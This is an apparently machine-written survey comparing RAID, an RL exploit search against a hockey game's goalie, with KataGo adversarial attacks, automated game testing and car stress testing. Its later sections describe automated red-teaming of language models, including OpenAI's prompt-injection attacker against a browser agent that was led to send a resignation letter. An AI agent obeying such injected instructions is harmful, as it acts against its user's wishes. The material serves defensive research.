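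Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on, using 256 visits. With a modest amount of search, it usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds as well. But the ninth attacker, which had trained specifically against the ninth defender, won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 visits, and it needed only about a quarter as much computing as the defender. A test suite of every previously known attack would have made that defender look close to safe.

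The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. This is a fairer test of a repair, like running a new exploit search after the developers finish. This attacker won 81% of games against the ninth defender at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's computing. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds had made some attacks much harder.

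All of these attackers still used a ring, and they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. A human player would hardly notice the difference in difficulty, but the network apparently didn't generalize from one ring to another. A trained goalie could have the same problem if its developers retrained it only against the exact shots that RAID had found.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a single, unchanging attack takes little computing. Across the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. They suggest developing faster ways to produce many varied attacks, so that the defender can learn from a larger collection. They also suggest continuing to update the defender while opponents are looking for exploits. A studio already does something like this when it patches an online game after release, though players may use the exploit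 for a while before the patch.

### Changing the network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the type of network might cause the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbouring areas, and it may have learned a local way of judging groups that fails when a group is large. A vision transformer can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer program that reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move.

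The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits without having trained against it. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. KataGo's *Releases* (2026) list experimental support for training transformers in May 2026, but these results are strong evidence that replacing the convolutional network isn't enough to fix the problem with rings. A deeper transformer or another design might do better.

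In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues reported a more promising result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They compared a network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional one that had the same number of blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original attacker, 30 from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%.

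The mixed network also predicted more accurately which stones in a ring would survive, so it probably improved because it evaluates these positions better. But Ju and colleagues tested it only against the old attacker and didn't train a new one to beat it. KataGo's May 2023 network did even better against that attacker, but lost nearly half its games after the attacker had trained against it.

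## Comparison with human testers and other automated game testing

EA's playtesters look for exploits in the NHL goalie by playing against it for hours at a time. They have to start again whenever the game changes, because a scoring trick depends on the combined timing of the skater, the puck and the goalie. If a developer lets the forward turn a little faster, a shot that the goalie used to stop may now go in, even though the goalie hasn't changed. Fuchs and colleagues developed RAID to reduce this repeated work.

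Studios also write scripts that play through parts of a game automatically, but developers will probably have to rewrite them after any change to the game (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021, *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

### What testing costs

In *Regression Testing of Massively Multiplayer Online Role-Playing Games* (2020), Wu, Yu and colleagues reported that three online games at the Chinese company NetEase each went through three internal builds a day.

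| Game | Professional testers | Commits a day | Commits a day per tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Justice* | 30 | Over 400 | Over 13 |
| *Revelation* | 12 | Over 300 | Over 25 |
| *Ghost* | 21 | Over 100 | About 5 |

*Justice* has 15,147 quests, which take more than 200 hours to complete even with shortcuts. Thirty testers working eight hours a day have 240 hours in total, so they could complete the quests about once in the time the studio produced three builds. In practice, the testers covered only the main story up to a certain level, and players found many of the remaining bugs after release.

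We can't infer EA's spending from these figures, because a huge role-playing game needs far more testing than a goalie facing one forward. The figures are also headcounts, not costs. Fuchs and colleagues say that testing takes a significant part of development budgets. Celemin (2025), of the game company Tencent, writes in *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* that testing a game fully with people would be prohibitively expensive. Neither source gives an amount.

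Outlook Respawn's *Square Enix to Automate 70% of QA With AI by 2027* (November 2025) reported the large publisher's public target of having generative AI handle 70% of its quality assurance and debugging tasks by the end of 2027. The company is working on this with the University of Tokyo. The target's effect on finding exploits depends on which tasks the company counts. Checking that players can finish every quest is repetitive and has a clear answer, while deciding whether a goalie is too easy to beat requires judgement.

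Early results with language models come from the first kind of task. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes TITAN, an agent that uses a large language model to play games and recognise bugs. In two commercial online role-playing games, TITAN completed 95% of its tasks and found four previously unknown bugs.

### Six matching exploits

The NHL study directly compares RAID with people only once, reporting that six strategies RAID found matched ones playtesters had found earlier. Fuchs and colleagues learned this when they showed the results of their first run to the development team. The agents could still find these exploits because the researchers had used an outdated build.

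This shows that the agents can rediscover weaknesses that people consider worth reporting. It doesn't show that RAID is better than the testers, or even how much of their work it could replace, because several figures are missing:

- **Exploits the agents missed.** If the testers knew of six exploits in that build, RAID found all of them. If they knew of 30, it missed four-fifths.
- **New exploits.** Fuchs and colleagues don't report how many strategies the first run produced, or whether the developers confirmed any exploit that the testers had missed.
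- **Testers' hours.** The researchers mention sessions lasting hours, but not how many sessions or testers it took to find the six.
- **Which strategies matched.** EA withheld this, so outsiders can't tell if the six were the easiest to find.

Some matches could also occur by chance. Suppose the shot types and shooting areas form 40 combinations, the testers have found exploits in 12 of them, and a program picks 19 at random. On average, it would match $12 \times 19/40 = 5.7$ of the testers' exploits. RAID keeps only strategies that score, rather than choosing at random, and the developers may have compared more than shot type and shooting area. But six matches are hard to evaluate without knowing how the developers decided that two strategies matched.

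A better test would give testers and RAID the same new build and record the staff hours and computing time each used. A person should then re-enact every strategy by hand, because the agents' style of movement could reveal which ones they found. An expert would review recordings of the re-enactments without knowing who had found each strategy, and count the distinct goalie mistakes.

### Strengths of people and agents

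| | Human testers | RAID |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | A build and a controller | A connection to the game, a reward, limits on the controls and a similarity rule |
| Running time | Hours of a person's attention | 14 hours for ten strategies, without supervision |
| Source of variety | Different experience, aims and playing styles | Random exploration and the rule against repeating a strategy |
| Fun and realism | Testers notice both as they play | The reward includes neither |
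| Checking a repair | Testers repeat the strategy by hand | A new search can miss an exploit that is still there |

Automation pays off only if the studio uses it often enough to recover the cost of setting it up. If setup takes $S$ staff hours, a manual search takes $H$ hours per build and reviewing the agents' finds takes $R$, the studio breaks even after

$$n = \frac{S}{H - R}$$

builds. With 200 hours of setup, 8 hours for a manual search and 2 hours for a review, that is about 34 builds. These numbers are invented, as Fuchs and colleagues don't report their setup time. A studio that tests one build a week would need eight months to break even. One that makes three builds a day would need less than two weeks of builds, but a single computer couldn't finish a ten-strategy search for each of them.

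Researchers disagree about how much work a change to a game creates. Bergdahl and colleagues expect to retrain their agents with little or no change to the setup, which is an advantage over scripts. Celemin stresses the resources needed to train agents and to try many settings and rewards until training works, and says that a studio must repeat this after every important change to a level. Both could be right about the NHL goalie, because the reward for a goal stays the same from build to build, but RAID has to retrain every agent.

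Bugs in unfinished games can also disrupt an agent's training, whereas a human tester would notice a bug and report it. Celemin observed that a bug affects a trained agent only while the bug is happening, but a single faulty frame during training can harm everything the agent learns afterwards.

Human testers also know what hockey should look like, which helps them recognise an absurd goal but may keep them from trying something no hockey player would do. Bergdahl and colleagues see an advantage in agents that don't know how the designers meant people to play. The hockey goals scored without a shot are an example. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise note in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, that human and automated testers can expose different defects. This is a reason to use both, and to judge RAID by the defects it finds that testers missed as well as by those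 they also found.

### Agents that explore a map

Most automated testing with learning agents has had aims other than beating an opponent. In an early EA project, Bergdahl and colleagues trained agents to reach goals in small test levels. An agent received a reward for moving towards the goal and an equal penalty for moving away.

In one level, the researchers removed the collision mesh from a wall, which let characters walk through it. A scripted agent followed its prepared map of walkable routes and went around the wall. The learning agent found the gap and used it as a shortcut. In another level, the researchers created five places where a character gets stuck. They marked where each attempt ran out of time, and the marks clustered at all five places.

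Shortest routes reveal only some of a map's faults. Once an agent knows a good route, it stops visiting the rest of the level. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore removed the goal and rewarded agents for going where few had been before. The reward for reaching a spot was

$$r = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{N}{500}\right),$$

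where $N$ counts the visits by all the agents together. The program treats positions within about 5 metres of each other as the same spot. A new spot earns almost 0.5, one with 250 visits earns 0.25, and one with 500 visits earns nothing.

With this reward, 320 agents explored 90% of a map 500 metres square in about 24 hours. Agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas. The learning agents found faults that the researchers had planted, such as a wall segment without collision, and others that they had not. In one place, characters got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the air and out of the map. In another, they skipped an elevator by climbing a sloping corner.

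Gordillo and colleagues argue that such agents should take over the search for general glitches so that human testers can concentrate on experiencing the game's main mechanics. In the NHL study, by contrast, the agents examine one of those main mechanics and people review the findings.

Later work has tried to make exploration more efficient. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found that several cooperating agents covered more of a 3D game than a single agent, and in less time. Celemin avoids retraining for every new level by using an agent already trained to move. A separate program sends it to poorly explored places, and the agent acts more randomly where the program has little data. In one hour, this system covered 2.5 times as much of the map as an agent that walked efficiently to random targets.

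### Exploring near a known route

A complete map of visited places still leaves someone to find the faults in it. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, another EA project, combined curiosity with recordings of people taking the intended route. In simplified notation, the agent's reward is

$$r = w\, r_{\text{new}} + (1 - w)\, r_{\text{demo}} + r_{\text{goal}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ rewards unfamiliar situations, $r_{\text{demo}}$ rewards behaviour that resembles the recordings, and $r_{\text{goal}}$ rewards reaching the target area. One network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network. Its error is large in situations it has rarely been trained on, so the error measures unfamiliarity and serves as $r_{\text{new}}$.

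At the start of each attempt, the program picks a random weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and gives it to the agent. The agent imitates people when $w$ is low and explores when it is high. Afterwards, among the attempts that reached the target with $w$ of at least 0.5, the program flags those with a high average $r_{\text{new}}$, because they got there by an unfamiliar path.

The researchers planted bugs around four target areas and recorded six demonstrations for each area.

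| Training method | Different states visited | Bugs found | Bugs flagged for designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and imitation, varying weight | 1.91 million | 13 | 13 |
| Curiosity and imitation, fixed equal weight | 1.14 million | 7 | 7 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 million | 10 | 3 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 million | 1 | 0 |

The purely curious agents visited 25% more states than the agents with a varying weight but found fewer bugs. Agents trained with the combined method also learned to get over a wall by exploiting a glitch that allowed endless jumps.

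Sestini and colleagues' method is the closest to RAID of the exploration methods here, because it looks for unintended ways to reach an intended goal. But it depends on good examples, and they warn that it can miss bugs far from the recorded routes. It would also have trouble with some hockey exploits, because a shot can look exactly like one in the recordings and still be a problem if it goes in 90% of the time.

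### Wuji and the need to make progress

Some bugs appear only after a player has completed a difficult task. An agent that just wanders may never complete the task, and one that only tries to win may miss the bugs. In *Wuji*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained agents both to progress through the game and to explore it.

Wuji uses multi-objective optimisation, which treats the two aims as separate scores. The usual rule is to discard an agent only if another is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Suppose agent A completes 90% of its missions and visits 200 states, B completes 40% and visits 900, and C completes 30% and visits 500. C is discarded because B beats it on both scores, while A and B stay because each beats the other on one. An evolutionary algorithm then creates new agents from those that remain, and reinforcement learning improves how they play.

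Before building Wuji, Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to design four test oracles. They then tried the system on a simple game and two popular commercial ones. In the commercial games it found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed. Three is a small number, but it shows that the agents found problems the developers didn't know about, which the NHL study does not show.

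Wu and colleagues consider Wuji impractical for games that change several times a day, because training many agents at once takes too much computation. Their method trains one agent and rewards it for completing the task, visiting rarely seen states, and finding behaviour that differs between the old build and the new one. They tested versions of it on one task from a commercial game, which contained seven bugs caused by updates.

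Random play visited the most states but found few that had changed between builds. An agent rewarded only for completing the task visited the fewest states. An agent rewarded for both completing the task and exploring found more of the changes and bugs. The experiment covered only one task, so the evidence is preliminary, but like the CCPT results, it suggests that visiting more states doesn't necessarily mean finding more bugs.

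### Covering the code with CA2

A player can visit every place in a game without running all of its code. A player standing in one spot might eat, attack or build something, and each action uses different functions, which are named pieces of code that do particular jobs. In *CA2*, Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues (2026), from McGill University and Ubisoft, trained agents to make a chosen function run. The agents see both the state of the game and the call stack, a list of the functions that the last action triggered.

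The reward is −1 at each step when the target function doesn't run and 0 when it does. Running a game with this kind of monitoring is slow, so the agents learned from recordings of human play instead of by playing. The most successful version learned to predict which action the person in the recording took next, given the target function and the recent history, and didn't use the reward.

The call stack raised this version's success rate from 48.8% to 56.5% in the survival game *Crafter* and from 41.2% to 47.2% in a simpler robot game. The share of functions that ran at least once increased from 93% to 97% in *Crafter* and from 72% to 79% in the robot game. With two other learning methods, success improved by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

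Adaikkappan and colleagues measure how well the agents reach functions and don't report finding any bugs. Their method could help retest a function after a developer changes it. But it would be a poor way to find the goalie's weaknesses, because the same functions may run whether he makes a save or lets in an easy goal.

### Why high coverage can miss an exploit

Coverage measures usually record whether something has happened, while an exploit depends on how often it works. After the first goal from a certain spot, "goal from this spot" is covered, whether the shot scores 1% or 90% of the time. Measuring the scoring rate takes many repeated attempts, which the map explorers' reward discourages because it shrinks with every visit.

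A strategy is also a sequence of actions, and there are far more sequences than individual actions. Suppose an attack has five decisions with six options each. Six attempts are enough to cover every option at every step, which could count as 100% coverage. But there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ possible attacks, and six attempts cover less than 0.1% of them. If only one combination fools the goalie, the search has almost certainly missed it.

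An exploit search has the opposite weakness. Once a hockey agent has learned to score, it has no reason to skate behind its own net, where a character might get stuck in the boards. If a certain deke crashes the game, the agent may learn to avoid it because a crash never leads to a goal. RAID then reports neither fault, even if its agents ran into both early in training.

A studio could recover some of that information by recording crashes and stuck characters throughout RAID's training instead of looking only at the finished agents. Gordillo and colleagues similarly suggest recording crashes and drops in frame rate during map exploration. The hockey agents have to make thousands of clumsy attempts before they learn to score, so checking those attempts for other faults would need little extra computing.

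## Comparison with red-teaming of language models and driving systems

Developers of other AI systems also train attackers to find weaknesses. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, train one model to provoke harmful answers from another. They call this *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find failures before others do. Researchers who work on collision avoidance train an agent to make a simulated aircraft or car crash by controlling the events around it. Each part of the hockey search has a counterpart in these two fields.

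| | Hockey goalie | Language model | Driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | The goalie | A chatbot, or an agent that uses a browser | The software that drives the car |
| What the attacker controls | A forward's sticks and buttons | Text that the model reads | The surroundings, such as a pedestrian |
| Reward | Goals, plus small payments for progress | A score for how harmful the reply is | A collision, reached by a likely path |
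| Limit that keeps attacks realistic | A human player's controls | A penalty for unusual text | A lower reward for unlikely events |
| Automatic judge | The game counts goals | A classifier or another language model | The simulator detects collisions |
| Question left for people | Did the designers want this shot to work? | Is the reply really harmful? | Could the car have avoided the collision? |

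### Training one language model to attack another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a design that several later studies build on. An attacker model writes a question, a target model answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability $r$ that the answer is offensive. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion weights, stayed the same throughout, as the NHL goalie did.

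Before any training, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions from a one-line instruction. The classifier flagged 3.7% of the answers, or about 18,400. The researchers then trained the attacker to imitate the questions that had worked, and continued with reinforcement learning, using the reward

$$-\log(1 - r).$$

The attacker receives a reward of 0.7 for an answer with a 50% chance of being offensive, 2.3 for one with a 90% chance and 4.6 for one with a 99% chance. The most successful attacker got an answer flagged as offensive more than 40% of the time.

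How much reinforcement learning improves an attacker depends on how often the attacker succeeds before training. *No Offense Taken* (2023) describes a smaller experiment with the same design. Reinforcement learning raised one attacker's success rate from 42% to 69%, but a weaker attacker's rate rose only from 3.7% to 4.2%. The weaker attacker probably had too few successes to learn from. The hockey agent gets small rewards before its first goal to avoid the same problem.

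An attacker that cares only about the classifier's score may stop writing normal sentences. These studies therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the language model that the attacker started as. If $x$ is the attack, $y$ the reply and $R(y)$ its score, the attacker's policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker's choice of words has moved from that of the original model $\pi_0$. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

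Perez and colleagues also compared the attackers' questions with ones that paid people had written to provoke a chatbot. The attacker trained with a stronger penalty wrote questions that were about as effective and varied as the human ones. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the trained attackers' questions. They concluded that people and programs concentrate on different failures. The same may be true of human and automated game testers.

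### Why the attacks become alike

In the run with the 40% success rate, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the same word. The cause is the same as in the 20 plain hockey runs, where a second way to score did not raise an agent's goal rate. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports a similar loss of variety when the reward for it was removed. One of the resulting attacks just repeats two words.

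In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how much the variety of attacks narrowed in three runs. A separate program turned each attack into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. By the end of training, the average distance between attacks on the same topic had fallen by 37 to 39%, while the share of topics on which the first attempt succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58 and 85%. The attacks had also become longer, and long texts tend to lie closer together, but the distance still fell by about 30% among attacks of similar length.

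Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then looked for the cause. In each round, the attacker writes 16 attacks on each of 96 topics. An attack earns $r_i = 1$ if the classifier counts it as a success and 0 otherwise. Training then weights each attack by how it compares with the other 15:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. A success gets the same weight if it is new or nearly identical to the other three.

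From the start, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set, and this held in each of 72 updates from the three earlier runs. Each update therefore pushes the attacker towards a narrower group. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the others, so the attacker is rewarded for staying close to what has already worked. This explanation fits the data well, but Tava didn't test it by changing the reward.

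### Paying for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for randomness and novelty:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term is a bonus for randomness, like the one in SAC. The two terms $B_i$ are higher for attacks that differ from all earlier ones, with one comparing sequences of words and the other comparing meanings. The weights $\lambda$ set the size of each bonus.

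The randomness bonus alone added little variety, and the novelty rewards added much more. Using both, an attacker with 137 million weights found 196 prompts that drew flagged replies from a version of Meta's Llama 2 about 50 times the attacker's size. That version had produced no flagged replies on an existing set of test prompts.

RAID withholds the reward for a known shot, while Hong and colleagues add a bonus for a new attack. The bonus needs careful tuning, because if success is worth 1 and complete novelty is worth 2, a completely new attack that fails gets a higher reward than a familiar one that works. RAID avoids this problem because it never rewards novelty itself.

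*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the attacker to choose each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If three attacks have rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, it should choose them 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the time. An attacker that maximises the average reward would never choose the third attack.

Attacks that are worded differently can still belong to the same category of harm. In examples from *Active Attacks* (2025), attackers with a novelty reward or proportional sampling produced attacks from a single category. The paper's method adapts the target during training so that the attacker moves from easy failures to harder ones, and it found attacks in 6 of 11 categories.

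Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) separated the choice of goal from the attack in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model write a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging the reply. The attacker then learned to achieve whichever goal it received, which prevents it from choosing only the easiest kind of harm. Someone testing a hockey game could similarly require some agents to score with a backhand and others with a wrist shot.

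The attacker still tended to use the same few tactics for every goal. Beutel and colleagues therefore let it make several attempts in a row and rewarded each success for differing in style from the previous attempts. They report considerably more variety than earlier general methods achieved.

Quality diversity links games and language models more directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, the thesis that includes the MADRID search for weaknesses in a football team, also applies a related evolutionary search, Rainbow Teaming, to language models. It alters stored prompts and keeps successful ones with different features. Researchers have used it to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. Anne and colleagues point out that such searches vary only the attacks against a fixed target, as RAID does.

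### Retraining the target

A developer can also block an attack, which forces the attacker to look for another. In the NHL study, someone would have to repair the goalie between runs to do this. With a language model, a program can collect the successful attacks and train the model to refuse them.

Tava compared a frozen target with one retrained automatically after every second round of attacks. A third run also retrained the target but halved the attacker's learning rate. The table shows how much of the original distance between attacks remained and what share of attacks succeeded against the original target.

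| Run | Variety left after 12 rounds | Success after 12 rounds | Variety left after 24 rounds | Success after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen target | 49.6% | 61% | 51.9% | 67% |
| Retrained target | 89.1% | 50% | 55.2% | 84% |
| Retrained target, slower attacker | 99.5% | 16% | 70.5% | 53% |

Retraining seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. The slower attacker kept more variety, partly because it had learned less.

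There was only one run of each kind, and the first two already differed after two rounds, before any retraining. Luck may explain some of the gap at round 12, although that gap is much larger than the variation between the three earlier runs at a similar stage. Each retraining also took only about 12 small steps, and more thorough retraining might have pushed the attacker further from its earlier exploits.

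RAID starts a new agent after each success, while Tava's attacker keeps its learned behavior from round to round. Restarting the attacker would show whether that behavior causes part of the narrowing.

### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained against a product already in use. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in an email or web page to make the agent act against the user's wishes.

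OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write such attacks. Before submitting an attack, the model can test a draft in a simulator that predicts what the browser agent would do and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times, so it learns more from each failure than a hockey agent that only sees the goalie make a save. It also has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the browser agent's reasoning.

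According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Some of these strategies steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an automatic out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but it gives no attack success rates before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became. A new attacker might also beat the new version, as happened after repairs to KataGo. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fortune (2025) reported that the browser company Brave had warned of the same weakness in all AI-powered browsers.

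### Searching for likely crashes

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find near mid-air collisions in tests of a prototype system that keeps aircraft apart. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, where deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than an older tree search did, and did so more efficiently.

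*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which an attacker chooses what happens around the system under test, such as a pedestrian's next movement. The simulator carries out the choice, lets the system respond, and returns how likely the choice was and whether a failure occurred. The attacker doesn't need access to the internals of the simulator or the system.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the aim as

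$$\max_{a_0, \ldots, a_T} P(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_T, a_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the attacker's action and $E$ the set of failures. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives collisions and near misses as examples of $E$.

A learning algorithm needs a reward at each step, and logarithms turn the product of the steps' probabilities into a sum. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) adds a penalty for attempts that end without a failure. In simplified form, the total for an attempt is

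$$\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid s_t) - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system fails,} \\ c + \beta f(s_T) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a fixed penalty and $f$ an optional hint, such as the remaining distance between the car and the pedestrian.

Suppose a pedestrian takes ten steps. The probabilities in this table are invented, and $f$ is left out.

| Pedestrian's path | Probability of each step | Result | Total |
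|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | 0.8 for all ten | No collision | $-2.2 - c$ |
| Hesitant walk | 0.5 for all ten | Collision | $-6.9$ |
| Walk with a sudden leap | 0.5 for nine, 0.0001 for one | Collision | $-15.4$ |

The hesitant walk scores higher than the leap, so testers learn about the more likely collision. But if the penalty $c$ is only 3, the ordinary walk scores −5.2, higher than both, so the attacker learns to avoid collisions. A penalty of 100 removes that incentive.

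Even then, the attacker may not find a collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that an attacker rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never reach a failure. A hint about distance can guide it, but a good hint is sometimes hard to design. Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to earlier situations and explores from there, found failures without a hint in scenarios that other learning methods couldn't solve.

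The hint applies only to attempts without a failure, so it can't change the ranking of the failures. The NHL study's reward for scoring chances has no such protection. In the earlier example, it favoured an ordinary shot with an 80% goal rate over an odd shot with a 90% goal rate. If the agent received that reward only when it missed, the totals would be

$$0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.85 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.025 \approx 0.90,$$

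and the odd shot would win. The bias wouldn't disappear in every case, but a studio could easily try this change.

Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that don't occur in another. To test a goalie, an agent could search for shots that beat the new build but not the old one. This would help testers find weaknesses introduced by a repair, though it could miss exploits that work in both builds.

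### Likely events and possible inputs

Stress testing allows a simulated pedestrian to do something very unlikely but reduces the attacker's reward for it. The hockey agent in the NHL study, by contrast, can use only the buttons on the controller but isn't penalized for pressing them in unusual combinations.

The difference suits the two problems. Pedestrians don't usually try to get hit, so the probability of a dangerous movement helps predict how often it will happen. Players, however, look for exploits deliberately. Suppose a trick requires six choices, and an ordinary player makes each one a tenth of the time. A player would find the trick by accident about once in a million attempts, but someone who has seen a video can repeat it every time. A reward for likely play would steer the hockey agent away from this kind of exploit.

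A penalty in the reward could still help account for how hard an exploit is to perform. The NHL study's limits treat every allowed input as equally easy, even if one strategy needs much more precise timing than another. A studio could subtract a little reward for each rapid change of direction, so that agents would prefer exploits that more players can perform.

Language-model attackers fall between these cases. The penalty in their objective splits into two parts:

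$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_0(x)\big] + \beta\, \mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

The first part rewards text to which the original model assigns high probability, just as stress testing rewards likely events. The second part rewards randomness.

Searching for likely text is a sensible way to find failures that ordinary users will run into, but it is less suitable for malicious users, who can paste in any string. Beutel and colleagues set aside methods that produce unnatural text because they wanted attacks that real users might write. A game controller limits every player, but whether to limit the search to likely text depends on which users the developer has in mind.

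### Goals, harmful answers and collisions

A language-model attacker can earn reward from an answer that the classifier misjudges, whereas a hockey game won't count a save as a goal. The four examples in the main text of Hong and colleagues' paper are polite but strange. In one, the target replied that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. Many of the 196 prompts counted as successful may therefore be false alarms.

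Even a fairly accurate classifier can mislead when real failures are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of offensive answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If it flags 3.7% of all answers, as it did before training in the study by Perez and colleagues, the true share of offensive answers is

$$\frac{0.037 - 0.02}{0.80 - 0.02} \approx 2.2\%,$$

and more than half of the flagged answers are harmless. These error rates are invented, but Perez and colleagues give similar advice. If a classifier makes many false alarms, they recommend treating its finds as candidates for people or other classifiers to check. Training can make the problem worse, because the attacker gets the same reward for fooling the classifier as for causing real harm.

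Agents that take actions can be easier to judge. A program can detect a letter sent by a browser agent almost as reliably as the NHL game counts a goal. A collision is also easy to detect, but the car may not be at fault, for example if a pedestrian walks into it while it is parked. The 2019 study of autonomous vehicles left a stricter definition of failure to future work.

A goal in the hockey game does not by itself show a flaw, since the designers may want the shot to work. Developers rarely want a chatbot to give a harmful answer, so confirming the harm is usually enough to show a flaw. In both fields, a fix can go too far and make a goalie unbeatable or a chatbot refuse harmless questions. To check for this, Tava gave the retrained targets 56 harmless prompts and found at most two more refusals than before.

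### Rare failures and their cost

RAID ignores strategies that score less than 10% of the time. That makes sense in hockey, where a shot that works once in a hundred attempts does little harm. An attack on a browser agent with the same success rate could be serious, because the attacker can send it to many people. If 500 agents read it and each has an independent 1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one does is

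$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Failures outside games can also do more harm. An unfair goal can spoil a match, but a browser agent might give away someone's money, and a car might kill a person. A studio can fix the most effective exploits and leave the rest, while a car developer also has to look for very rare failures, because a fault that causes one crash in a million trips would cause about ten in ten million.

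### From shot positions to text

Both searches have far too many possible inputs to try them all. If the hockey controls allow 3,750 combinations at each decision, as in the earlier estimate, five seconds of play at 12 decisions a second allow about $10^{214}$ sequences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, an attack 300 pieces long can take $10^{1500}$ forms.

A bigger difference is that testers can summarise a hockey strategy by where and how the agent shot, while text has no such obvious summary. Two attacks can use the same trick with few words in common, and an important difference between attacks can come down to a single word in otherwise similar text.

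Testing conditions differ too. A studio can run the search in the game it plans to sell, and a chatbot's developer can test the model itself. A car developer has to rely on simulated roads, pedestrians and sensors, so a simulated crash might not happen on a real road. Browser agents have a similar problem because websites and inboxes change constantly.

Fuchs and colleagues did not test RAID on a language model. They mention text-generating agents only as future work, among several areas that would need a different definition of variety. A straightforward version for language models would sort successful attacks into families, list each family, and stop rewarding attacks from the listed families.

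Tava's data suggest that this might not be enough. In one run, attacks, both successful and unsuccessful, became more evenly spread across families during training, but the average distance between attacks from the same family on the same topic fell from 0.208 to 0.130. A list of families would have shown more variety even though the attacks within each family became more alike. RAID could have the same problem with text that it had with goals scored without a shot.
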